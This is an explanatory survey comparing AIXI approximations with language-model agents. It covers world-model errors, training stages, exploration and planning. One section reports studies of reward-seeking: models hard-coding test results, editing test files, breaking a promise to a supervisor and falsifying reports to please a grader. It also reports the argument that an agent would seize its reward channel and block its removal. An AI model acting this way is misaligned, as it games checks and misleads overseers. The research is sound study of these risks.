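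The training data must also cover the actions the ideal policy would take. In the example with the untried 90% action, the training error was zero and the agent's own coverage ratio was 1, but the ideal policy's ratio was infinite.

A single untried action can make $\kappa$ infinite, so Suwandi gives another version of the bound with a cut-off $c$. The network's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most $\delta+\sqrt{(\ln 2/2)\,c\,\eta}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the policy enters a branch with a ratio above $c$. With $c=10$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.02$, the estimate is off by at most 0.21.

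Coverage gets worse quickly as plans get longer. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the behaviour policy chose at random. Each of the roughly one million possible sequences came up about once in a million episodes. The model correctly predicts a 50% chance of reward for all of them except "always left", for which it predicts 75% when the true chance is 25%. This error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the log loss, but a planner that compares all the sequences will choose "always left".

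Robotics experiments show the same effect. A common planner in robotics, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples new ones near them, and repeats. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that once a model's errors are large, this planner selects the actions whose value the model overestimates most, and a larger search worsens the problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved.

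The choice of planner may matter less than expected. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns several planners predicted with those they got. All overestimated their returns by similar amounts, and there was no evidence that a gradient-based planner exploited the model more than a sampling one. The training of the value estimates alone made some overestimation likely.

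*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result. If policies differ in their true value, a model must either rank them all correctly, rate them all as equal, or put at least one pair in the wrong order. That pair may consist of two policies that no planner would choose, so the error may be harmless. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed form of this kind of error.

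### Learning from whole transcripts

Suwandi's bounds apply to a model that predicts percepts *given* the agent's actions. A model trained on whole transcripts also learns to predict the actions, and can then treat its own actions as evidence.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Transcripts of the expert's choices record only which box was opened and what was inside. A model trained on them learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its chance of doing so is 50%.

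The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model's choice is a guess and so provides no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model updates its beliefs about hidden facts only on what follows an action and not on the action itself. AIXI's mixture over environments already works this way. The problem also disappears if the observations reveal whatever the expert knew.

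An agent is sometimes right to treat its own action as evidence, as when it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Ortega and colleagues point out that telling these cases from the mistaken ones requires knowledge of the causal structure, which the transcripts alone may not provide.

Wyeth and Hutter found a related weakness in joint AIXI, which applies the universal mixture to actions and percepts together. In their test environment, each percept is a copy of the action before it. If a mixture over environments gives this environment a weight of 1/1000, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds 10 bits, whatever the agent does. The joint mixture's loss has no such limit, because for some sequences of actions the total probability it gives to the correct percepts goes to zero.

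This happens because the joint mixture's guarantee covers only sequences that one of its programs generates in full, and no program generates an uncomputable sequence of actions. The mathematics comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which analyzes sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. The paper also gives a partial remedy. The mixture's probabilities add up to less than 1, and if they are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture learns any deterministic computable rule of this kind.

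Wyeth and Hutter thought this remedy was unlikely to work for noisy environments. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a joint predictor with a reflective oracle can learn noisy rules too. The oracle allows a hypothesis that uses the rule to predict percepts and the predictor's own forecasts for actions. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a limited amount. Since both give the same forecasts for the actions, that limit applies to the percepts alone.

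Transcripts can also leave out so much that a model predicts them as well as possible but lacks what a planner needs to evaluate other actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden bit and noisy readings of it. One action redraws the bit at random and the other keeps it. If the transcripts come from a controller that never keeps the bit for more than two cycles in a row, a model with a finite number of internal states can predict them as well as possible. Predicting what would happen if an agent kept the bit for longer takes infinitely many states, because each new reading shifts the odds further.

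### Whether a real model meets the conditions

Suwandi's bounds apply to any architecture, but nobody has shown that a deployed model meets their conditions. The training error $\eta$ refers to predictions of percepts in episodes of interaction, so a low loss on ordinary text or on the actions in a transcript doesn't bound it. Measuring $\eta$ would require the loss of the exact mixture, which is unknown for any realistic collection of environments. The setting also assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on the recorded history, which is false for the expert with the boxes.

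Limited memory adds an error that training can't remove. Suppose the first percept is a coin flip and the second repeats it. A model that no longer has access to the first percept incurs one extra bit of loss on the second, however long it trains. With $w=1/1024$ and $\kappa=1$, a training error of one bit raises the bound on squared error from 14 to more than 1,400.

For a universal mixture, no single computable predictor can keep $\eta$ below a fixed limit as episodes get longer. Suwandi proves this with an argument like Putnam's. The bounds can still hold for episodes of a fixed length or for a narrower class of environments. Even then, the planning bound only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as a planner that uses the exact mixture, and that planner may do badly if its prior is dogmatic.

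## How a language-model agent works and decides

Suwandi's bounds concern an agent that predicts percepts with a network and chooses its actions with a separate planner. Most language-model agents have no separate planner. One network generates all of the agent's text, including commands, which the scaffolding runs. If a user asks such an agent to fix a calendar program that shows some appointments a day early, its next action depends on several stages of training, and usually only the last one, reinforcement learning, uses a reward.

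### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and code. The network learns how programs, bug reports and discussions of time zones usually continue. During pretraining, it takes no actions and gets no reward. A model fresh from pretraining might well continue the user's request with a second complaint, because one complaint often follows another on a forum.

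The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. It still involves no reward and normally uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on example transcripts in which a person or another model completes a task. The model learns to write tool calls and picks up habits such as reading a file before editing it. The problem that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the prize and the frog can arise here. An expert who already knows where the bug is opens the right file at once, and a model that imitates the expert may open a file just as confidently without knowing where the bug is.

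Some developers add a stage that trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely. One such method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the developers of the open model family Olmo 3 used between imitation and reinforcement learning. Different stages can have opposite effects on the same behaviour. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the models wrote that they might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with imitation, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning.

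In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a program scores each attempt. For a coding task, the score might be 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) stresses that people design the sandbox but don't judge what happens in it, since the program checks only whether the model completed the task.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares the scores. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success gets an "advantage" of $(1-0.25)/0.43$, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing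 from the task.

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, which limits what it can teach directly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within each group. It levels off at the share of tasks the model can solve at least once in a given number of attempts.

The change to the weights can also be simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined 8 models and 7 training algorithms and found that a single dominant direction of change (the "rank-1" part of the update) accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This part grew so steadily that extrapolating from early training sped up the process by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance. Even a simple change to the weights can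 have complicated effects on behaviour.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) examined which part of an agent's work improves with reinforcement learning. The agents answer questions by searching for information, and Selvendran divided this work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran then had the versions from before and after training work on the same question together, assigning each role to one of the two versions, in all 16 possible combinations.

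Reinforcement learning raised the share of exactly correct answers by up to 32 percentage points. Better search queries never contributed more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting the answer. For smaller models that came straight from pretraining, the gain depended on reasoning and search decisions improving together. The experiments used fairly small, older models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, so the proportions may differ in current agents.

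### The running loop

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. When the user sends the request about the calendar, the scaffolding assembles a context, which is all the text the network will read. It typically contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the request itself and any notes from earlier sessions. Then a loop begins:

1. The model generates reasoning text, for example a guess that the program converts appointments to the wrong time zone.
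2. It generates a tool call, such as a command to search the code for time-zone conversions.
3. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the context.
4. The model continues from the longer context, either with more reasoning and another call or with a final answer.

The agent might find the conversion, write a test that reproduces the error, change one line and run all the tests. If two other tests fail, it reads their output and revises the change. The context can fill up during a long task, so the scaffolding shortens or summarises the older parts, and the agent may save notes to a file. What it has learned about this calendar program exists only in the context and in files. A new session starts with the same weights, so without the notes the agent would have to find the conversion again.

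In ordinary use, a line of test output such as "2 failed, 41 passed" is an observation rather than a reward. No part of the system adds it to a running total or uses it to update the weights. It affects the next action because training has made certain continuations likely after a failed test. The developer may later train a new model on records of such sessions, but this doesn't change the current agent.

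A cruder kind of selection continues after training. The examples in *Alignment by Socialization* are a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. Both decisions affect which instances keep working, but neither has to change any weights.

The agent's policy follows from the way it generates text. At each step the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The probability of an action $a$ after history $h$ is therefore

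$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,z),$$

where $z$ runs over all the reasoning texts the model could write first. Suppose the reasoning blames the time zone in 70% of runs and the date parser in 30%. If the agent edits the parser in 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, the overall probability of that edit is $0.7\cdot0.1+0.3\cdot0.9=0.34$. A single run samples only one reasoning text, so the same request can lead to different edits.

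This formula doesn't require an estimate of future reward. The reasoning text may include a comparison of the likely results of two edits, but the software doesn't require one, and the action need not follow from the comparison.

Coding suits this loop because the agent can run tests and correct its own mistakes. Language-model agents now complete many substantial software tasks with little help. Research is harder because there is often no quick way to check whether an idea is good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from InnovationEval. Automating AI R&D is a demanding standard, and an agent that doesn't meet it may still do a large share of the programming involved.

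### Exploration

For the calendar agent, exploring could mean using a step to reproduce the error before trying a fix. Whether an agent explores enough is hard to measure in such a task, so *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler one. A model repeatedly chooses among five buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 60%, and each of the others does so with a probability of 40%. The prompt contains the rules and the results so far, and the model's weights stay fixed.

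The best button is easy to miss. If it pays nothing on the first few presses, an agent that always takes the button with the highest average may never press it again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted the runs of 100 rounds in which the best button did not come up at all in the second half. They compared GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when they ran the tests, with standard algorithms:

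| Method | Best button absent from the second half |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% of runs |
| Greedy (always the highest average so far) | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore, a summary of results and a request to reason | 30% |
| The same, with an extra reminder to reason | 0% |

Each figure for GPT-4 comes from only ten runs, but GPT-4 also did well with the last prompt in 40 longer runs. With two other prompts, GPT-4 avoided this failure only by pressing all the buttons about equally often, which is useless. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not explore satisfactorily with any prompt.

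The successful prompt failed without the summary, which listed the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that producing such a summary is difficult in a more complicated environment. The agent may have tried each action only once or twice, in different situations, so there are no meaningful averages to list.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, relied less on the model to explore by itself. They took an existing algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, and assigned its steps to three language models. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling for tasks that restart after each episode:

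1. The first model reads a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes down one plausible hypothesis about the environment.
2. The second chooses actions for a whole episode as if this hypothesis were true.
3. The third reads what happened and revises the text.

One of the tasks was Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The hypothesis is one possible word, and the text records what the feedback has shown about the letters. The designer can also add prior knowledge to the text in ordinary language. But the text is only a rough substitute for a Bayesian posterior, because the third model is not guaranteed to change the stated uncertainty by the right amount.

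Arumugam and Griffiths found that, in language tasks that require careful exploration, their method could do considerably better than three earlier designs for language-model agents. They measured performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. One of the earlier designs, Reflexion, has a model write advice to itself after each episode.

The choice of language model also mattered. In a task with random transitions, the version with GPT-4o kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the version with o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, had regret about as low as the ordinary algorithm's. Performance in random environments still got worse as the number of states and actions grew, which Arumugam and Griffiths attribute to poor planning by the language models.

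Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. It is also unclear how well results from the button game apply to coding, where an agent can often gather information easily by reading a file. The studies show that scaffolding can get a model to explore when a plainer prompt does not, so a test of an agent's exploration measures the model and the scaffolding together.

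### Planning

A language model can also serve as the world model in a search. Reasoning via Planning, a 2023 method, does this with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of planner MC-AIXI-CTW uses. The language model proposes actions and predicts the state each would lead to. For the calendar bug, such a search could compare several edits by having the model predict which tests would pass after each one.

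In-Context Policy Iteration, another of the designs that Arumugam and Griffiths tested, uses language models as a simulator, without a search tree. One model predicts the next state, a second predicts the reward, and a third chooses the later actions in the simulation. The agent averages the simulated returns for each available action and takes the action with the highest average. The simulated behaviour should improve as the agent learns from its own recent episodes. This is similar to Self-AIXI, with language models in place of the two universal mixtures.

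Like any planner with an imperfect model, such methods favour actions whose results the model overrates. A coding agent can often do better by making an edit, running the real tests and undoing the edit if they fail. Simulation is more useful when a mistake would be serious or irreversible, such as deleting a customer's data.

An agent can also plan without an explicit search. The chess network that Genewein and colleagues describe plays well without one, though it learned from a program that does search. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes agents that plan without having learned from such a program. They are recurrent networks with no built-in planning procedure, trained by model-free reinforcement learning in ForageWorld, a simulated environment where an agent has to explore, remember food patches and survive.

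The networks nevertheless developed systematic exploration, a memory that combined several facts about each patch, and what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call implicit future planning. The researchers needed methods from neuroscience to find this, because they could not see it from the networks' reward alone. These were not language models, so the result shows only that lacking a search procedure doesn't rule out planning. A language model can also work through future steps in its reasoning text.

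### Does training make models seek reward?

During reinforcement learning, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards usually lead to the same actions. A coding model that does either will fix the calendar and pass the tests. The actions can differ when, for example, the tests are faulty or the model can edit them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scorer in training or a monitor after deployment, so a model can be reward-seeking in ordinary use even though it receives no reward there.

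Many models exploit faulty scoring. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test results directly into their code, train on test data or play down problems. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* built four games with loopholes and found that models trained in them often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. But such exploits can be narrow habits, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without any idea of a grader.

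Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader also changed its behaviour. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same tasks, with prompts that did not mention the preferences.

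The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how a model behaves, so the model can't copy behaviour from them. They always include an opposing authority because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader wants. In preliminary experiments without one, that kind of inference made the results useless.

Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R_1$ is the rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the rate when the grader prefers double quotes, the measure is

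$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly all cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of the four evaluations.

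They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

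In another test, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. The documents stated that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
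|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most runs. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

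One transcript also contains simple planning in words. The late checkpoint's reasoning text includes the option of an honest refusal, a prediction that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark the attempt as failed, and a decision to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Learning to cheat had made both more responsive to the grader. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than that.

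Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In December 2026, vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

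The negative result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable measurements, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the setup doesn't suit it. It is also quite possible that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that, in the same model family, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can notice a test without trying to please its grader.

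### Why one training run might differ from another

Several recent papers treat reinforcement learning as a kind of natural selection among behaviours, in which a behaviour can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small table of action probabilities trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions could also have another trait. This trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

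How common a behaviour is at the start also affects how fast it grows. In the formula from *Beam Model Technical Report*, each batch of training increases the log-weight of a behaviour by

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that contain it, $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those attempts and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. A behaviour in 40% of attempts with an advantage of 0.2 therefore grows faster than one in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and emphasises the stages before reinforcement learning. Two models could go through the same reinforcement learning and end up with different habits because imitation had left them with different starting points.

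Training on a wider variety of tasks may also favor reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a mathematical model in which each attempt either includes reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or uses task-specific skills. Both approaches can eventually earn the full reward, but practice in one environment also strengthens an approach in similar ones. Suppose one round of practice in an environment strengthens reward-seeking by 1 unit there and by 0.1 in every other environment. After one round in each of 100 environments, reward-seeking gains $1+99\cdot0.1=10.9$ units in each, while a skill that works in only one environment gains 1.

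In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. It must also earn more reward on average at the start and transfer between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, such as a strict division of attempts into two types, and includes no measurements from a trained language model.

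Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, extends this approach with Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It tests the method on several models and training setups. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking. Nobody has shown that variety in training explains the difference between the results for o3 and Olmo.

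The argument from variety also applies to harmless habits. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic probably generalises well across tasks and is not reward-seeking. The same could be true of reading error messages carefully. Whether reward-seeking spreads faster than these habits depends on how much extra reward it earns. *Physics of RL* suggests measuring this first in small models whose starting habits researchers can control.

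## Where language-model agents match AIXI's approximations and where they do not

The table compares a typical language-model agent with the three main approximations of AIXI. For Self-AIXI and AIQI, it describes the versions that no computer can run, because those are the ones with a full optimality proof.

| | MC-AIXI-CTW | Self-AIXI | AIQI | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of hypotheses | Suffix trees of bounded depth | Computable environments and policies, and others that use a reflective oracle | Predictors of returns, including ones that use a reflective oracle | No fixed list: whatever the network can compute, plus explanations and programs it writes |
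| Source of the prior | Length of a tree's code | Program length | Any positive weights, for example by program length | Human text and code, the network's architecture, later training |
| Learning | Exact Bayesian update after every percept | Bayesian updates after every action and percept | Bayesian update whenever a return is complete | Weights change only in training; afterwards, the context and saved notes |
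| Planning | Tree search 2 to 12 cycles ahead | No search; predicts its own later behaviour | No search; predicts each action's return | No required search; may compare options in its reasoning text |
| Reward during use | Part of every percept | Part of every percept | Part of every percept | Usually none |
| Exploration | Random actions, fewer over time | A small fixed share of random actions | A small fixed share of random actions | Depends on training, prompt and scaffolding |
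| What is proved | Limits on prediction error | Reward eventually close to the best possible, given a grain of truth | Reward eventually close to the best possible, given a grain of truth | Nothing about the agent as a whole |

The agents with strong theorems about reward cannot run, and the agents that run have no such theorem.

### Hypotheses, memory and exploration

MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent a reward that arrives on every prime-numbered cycle. A language-model agent that suspects such a rule can write a short program to list the primes and compare the output with its log of past rewards. It can also state a hypothesis in words. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) describes a rock-paper-scissors agent that writes down different explanations of its opponent's moves, evaluates them and acts on the best one. Natural language suits this task because there are far too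 many possible strategies to list in advance.

Unlike a Bayesian mixture, a language-model agent has no list of weighted candidate hypotheses. If nothing in its training or context suggests primes, it may never test a hypothesis that involves them, and no theorem limits how long it can go without doing so.

Kim and Lee point out that the theory of universal agents does not address forgetting, because it assumes a perfect Bayesian learner. A language-model agent does forget, and if a summary of its context leaves out that a command failed, the agent may well try that command again.

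Exploration is difficult for all four agents, and language models often don't explore when they need to. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a general objective often committed early to a worse option.

Knowledge from text can also distort exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that semantic priors bias how language models explore in context. For example, a model might prefer a button labelled "gold" to one labelled "B" before pressing either. The same kind of knowledge could help when there are too many actions to try. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests models in two roles: suggesting a few candidates from a large set of actions, and picking the best action from a record of past results. In the second role, reasoning models did better than others but were often slow or expensive.

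### One game, three agents

Biased rock-paper-scissors, in which the opponent repeats rock after winning with it, shows how much the starting point matters.

MC-AIXI-CTW receives each round of rock-paper-scissors as six bits: two for its own move, two for the opponent's and two for the reward. It has no built-in information that the bits stand for moves or that paper beats rock. Veness and colleagues had it play almost entirely at random while it learned, and after 10,000 rounds about 90% of its moves were still random. Against a random player, the opponent repeats a winning rock in one round out of seven, so 10,000 rounds contain about 1,430 examples.

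The context trees use these examples inefficiently. The agent's current move comes after the last result in the string of bits, so a tree has to split on that move before it can use the result. The agent must therefore learn the opponent's habit separately for each of its own three moves, even though its move doesn't affect what the opponent plays.

Take one of these three cases and suppose that rock has the code 00. After $k$ repeated rocks, the KT estimators for the two bits give another rock a probability of

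$$\left(\frac{k+\tfrac12}{k+1}\right)^2.$$

This is 25% at first, 56% after one example, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The full mixture is slower at first because it also gives weight to trees that miss the pattern.

With an accurate model, the planner can find the rest of the strategy. Over four rounds, starting with scissors is worth 0.81 points, while starting with rock or paper is worth 0.56. Scissors' advantage comes entirely from later rounds, so an agent that looked only one round ahead would rate all three moves equally.

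AIQI-CTW, the runnable version of AIQI, reaches the same strategy without predicting the opponent's moves. While it plays at random, its total reward over four rounds averages 0 whichever move it makes in an ordinary round. After a loss to rock, however, the average is 1 if it plays paper, 0 if it plays rock and −1 if it plays scissors. The first thing it can learn is therefore to play paper after losing to rock.

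Once it does this reliably, the returns in ordinary rounds change. If it still plays randomly in those rounds, the four-round total averages 0.51 after scissors and 0.21 after the other moves. Its records favor scissors only after this change. These figures ignore discounting and the old counts from random play, which slow the change.

As a hypothetical comparison, suppose a language-model agent's prompt describes the whole game, including the opponent's habit. The agent can work out the best strategy by reasoning alone, and if it follows that strategy without mistakes, it earns the best possible average of 0.25 from the first round. It has learned nothing from play, because the prompt supplied the model of the opponent that MC-AIXI-CTW took thousands of rounds to learn.

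Suppose the prompt explains rock-paper-scissors but doesn't mention the opponent's habit of repeating rock after winning with it. Human text contains many remarks about players who repeat a winning move, so an ideal reasoner might give this habit a probability of 1% and random play 99%. Each time the opponent wins with rock and plays it again, the odds in favour of the habit triple. After seven repeats they are 2,187 to 99, a probability of about 96%. Even if the reasoner chose its own moves at random, it would see seven repeats from such an opponent in about 50 rounds on average. A real language model may update less accurately, but the calculation shows how much it helps to start with a suitable hypothesis.

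*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Four language models each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 programmed opponents. The prompts followed the instructions from an earlier study with 411 people, who knew that each opponent's strategy was fixed but didn't know what it was. A win earned 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The simpler opponents followed, 90% of the time, a rule based on recent moves.

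Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did, and they approached the best possible win rate sooner against the simpler opponents. None of them could exploit the most complex of the opponents. The open model gpt-oss-120b got worse as the game went on, which Wang and colleagues attribute to difficulty with long contexts. A Bayesian mixture that contained the opponent's fixed rule should improve with more rounds, so gpt-oss-120b was not behaving like one.

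Wang and colleagues then searched for simple programs that predict each player's next move. The programs for the three stronger models have two parts. One records how well each move has done after each pair of previous moves, a little like AIQI's return estimates. The other predicts the opponent's next move, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. Wang and colleagues say these programs fit the data but don't claim that the language models work this way inside.

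Both parts of these programs look only one round ahead. In the biased game, such a player would learn to answer a winning rock with paper but would have no reason to choose scissors in ordinary rounds. If it played randomly in those rounds, it would average 0.10 points per round instead of the 0.25 it could get by choosing scissors. The experiment shows that language models can quickly find patterns in an opponent's play, but not that they would discover the two-step plan of playing scissors and then answering a winning rock with paper on their own.

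Later training may also make the pattern harder to find. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), every further-trained model was more predictable in some rounds of rock-paper-scissors than the base models were in any round. In the biased game, a model that nearly always played rock would almost never lose to rock, so the pattern it needs to exploit would rarely appear.

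### What AIXI implies for safety

Whether language-model agents approximate AIXI matters for safety because researchers have drawn several warnings and proposals from AIXI.

The best-known warning about agents of this type came in 2022, when Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently capable one would try to take control of its own reward. In their example, a box displays how well things are going as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

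Suppose the box shows 0.6, 1,000 cycles remain and the agent loses one cycle's reward by running the test. Even if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10%, it gains about $0.1\cdot0.4\cdot999\approx40$ points on average by testing and loses 0.6. If the hypothesis is right, the agent then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card. With only five cycles left, the expected gain is 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 lost, so the agent does better by not testing. The warning therefore depends on a long horizon as well as on the wish for reward.

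A second warning is that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. AIXI has also inspired designs for safer agents. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter proposed one that plans for the worst case among its most plausible models and lets a human mentor act when the mentor is likely to do better.

### A predictor plus a planner

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, combines two ideas that lend some support to pretraining a very large model on very broad data. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that an agent can do most of what AIXI does through prediction, and training on log loss could in principle produce an increasingly universal predictor. Following AIXI's "recipe" would then mean adding scaffolding for explicit planning and decision-making. The paper calls it an open question how far today's scaffolding provides these, or how far reinforcement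 learning teaches a model to plan and make decisions implicitly.

Language-model agents match AIXI's approximations better in prediction than in planning, although the evidence that language models approximate universal prediction is disputed. Ordinary scaffolding doesn't compare the predicted rewards of several plans. A method that runs a tree search with a language model as the simulator comes much closer to AIXI's approximations.

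*From AGI to ASI* also specifies that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, corresponds to an untrained network together with its training method. A trained language model should be compared with AIXI after AIXI has received the same training data.

The language model's head start in rock-paper-scissors is an advantage over MC-AIXI-CTW, but not over AIXI. If AIXI had the model's training text in its history, it could also use what people have written about the game, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW could not, because its 32-bit context holds only four characters of ordinary text. Counting only the rounds played also leaves out the enormous amount of data used to train the language model.

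If developers built an agent exactly to this recipe, with a reward to maximise over a long horizon, the warnings about reward and priors would apply fairly directly. The pessimistic design would also carry over, because developers could change how the separate planner compares its options. Most current agents have no separate planner to change, and the warning about reward applies to them only if training has produced similar long-term planning inside the network.

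### The best approximation so far

Members of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, make the stronger claim that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI. They also say that today's AI looks more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning.

Unlike many standard reinforcement-learning methods, AIXI doesn't assume that an agent keeps returning to the same states or can recover from any mistake. Those assumptions also fail for a coding agent, which acts on a long history that never repeats exactly and can't undo the deletion of a customer's only backup. Both AIXI and the coding agent have to generalise from earlier experience to new situations, since trying everything would be too slow or too dangerous.

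Language-model agents resemble AIXI's approximations much less in reward and planning. Members of AIXI Labs concede that reinforcement learning produces a policy without explicit planning that an observer could inspect.

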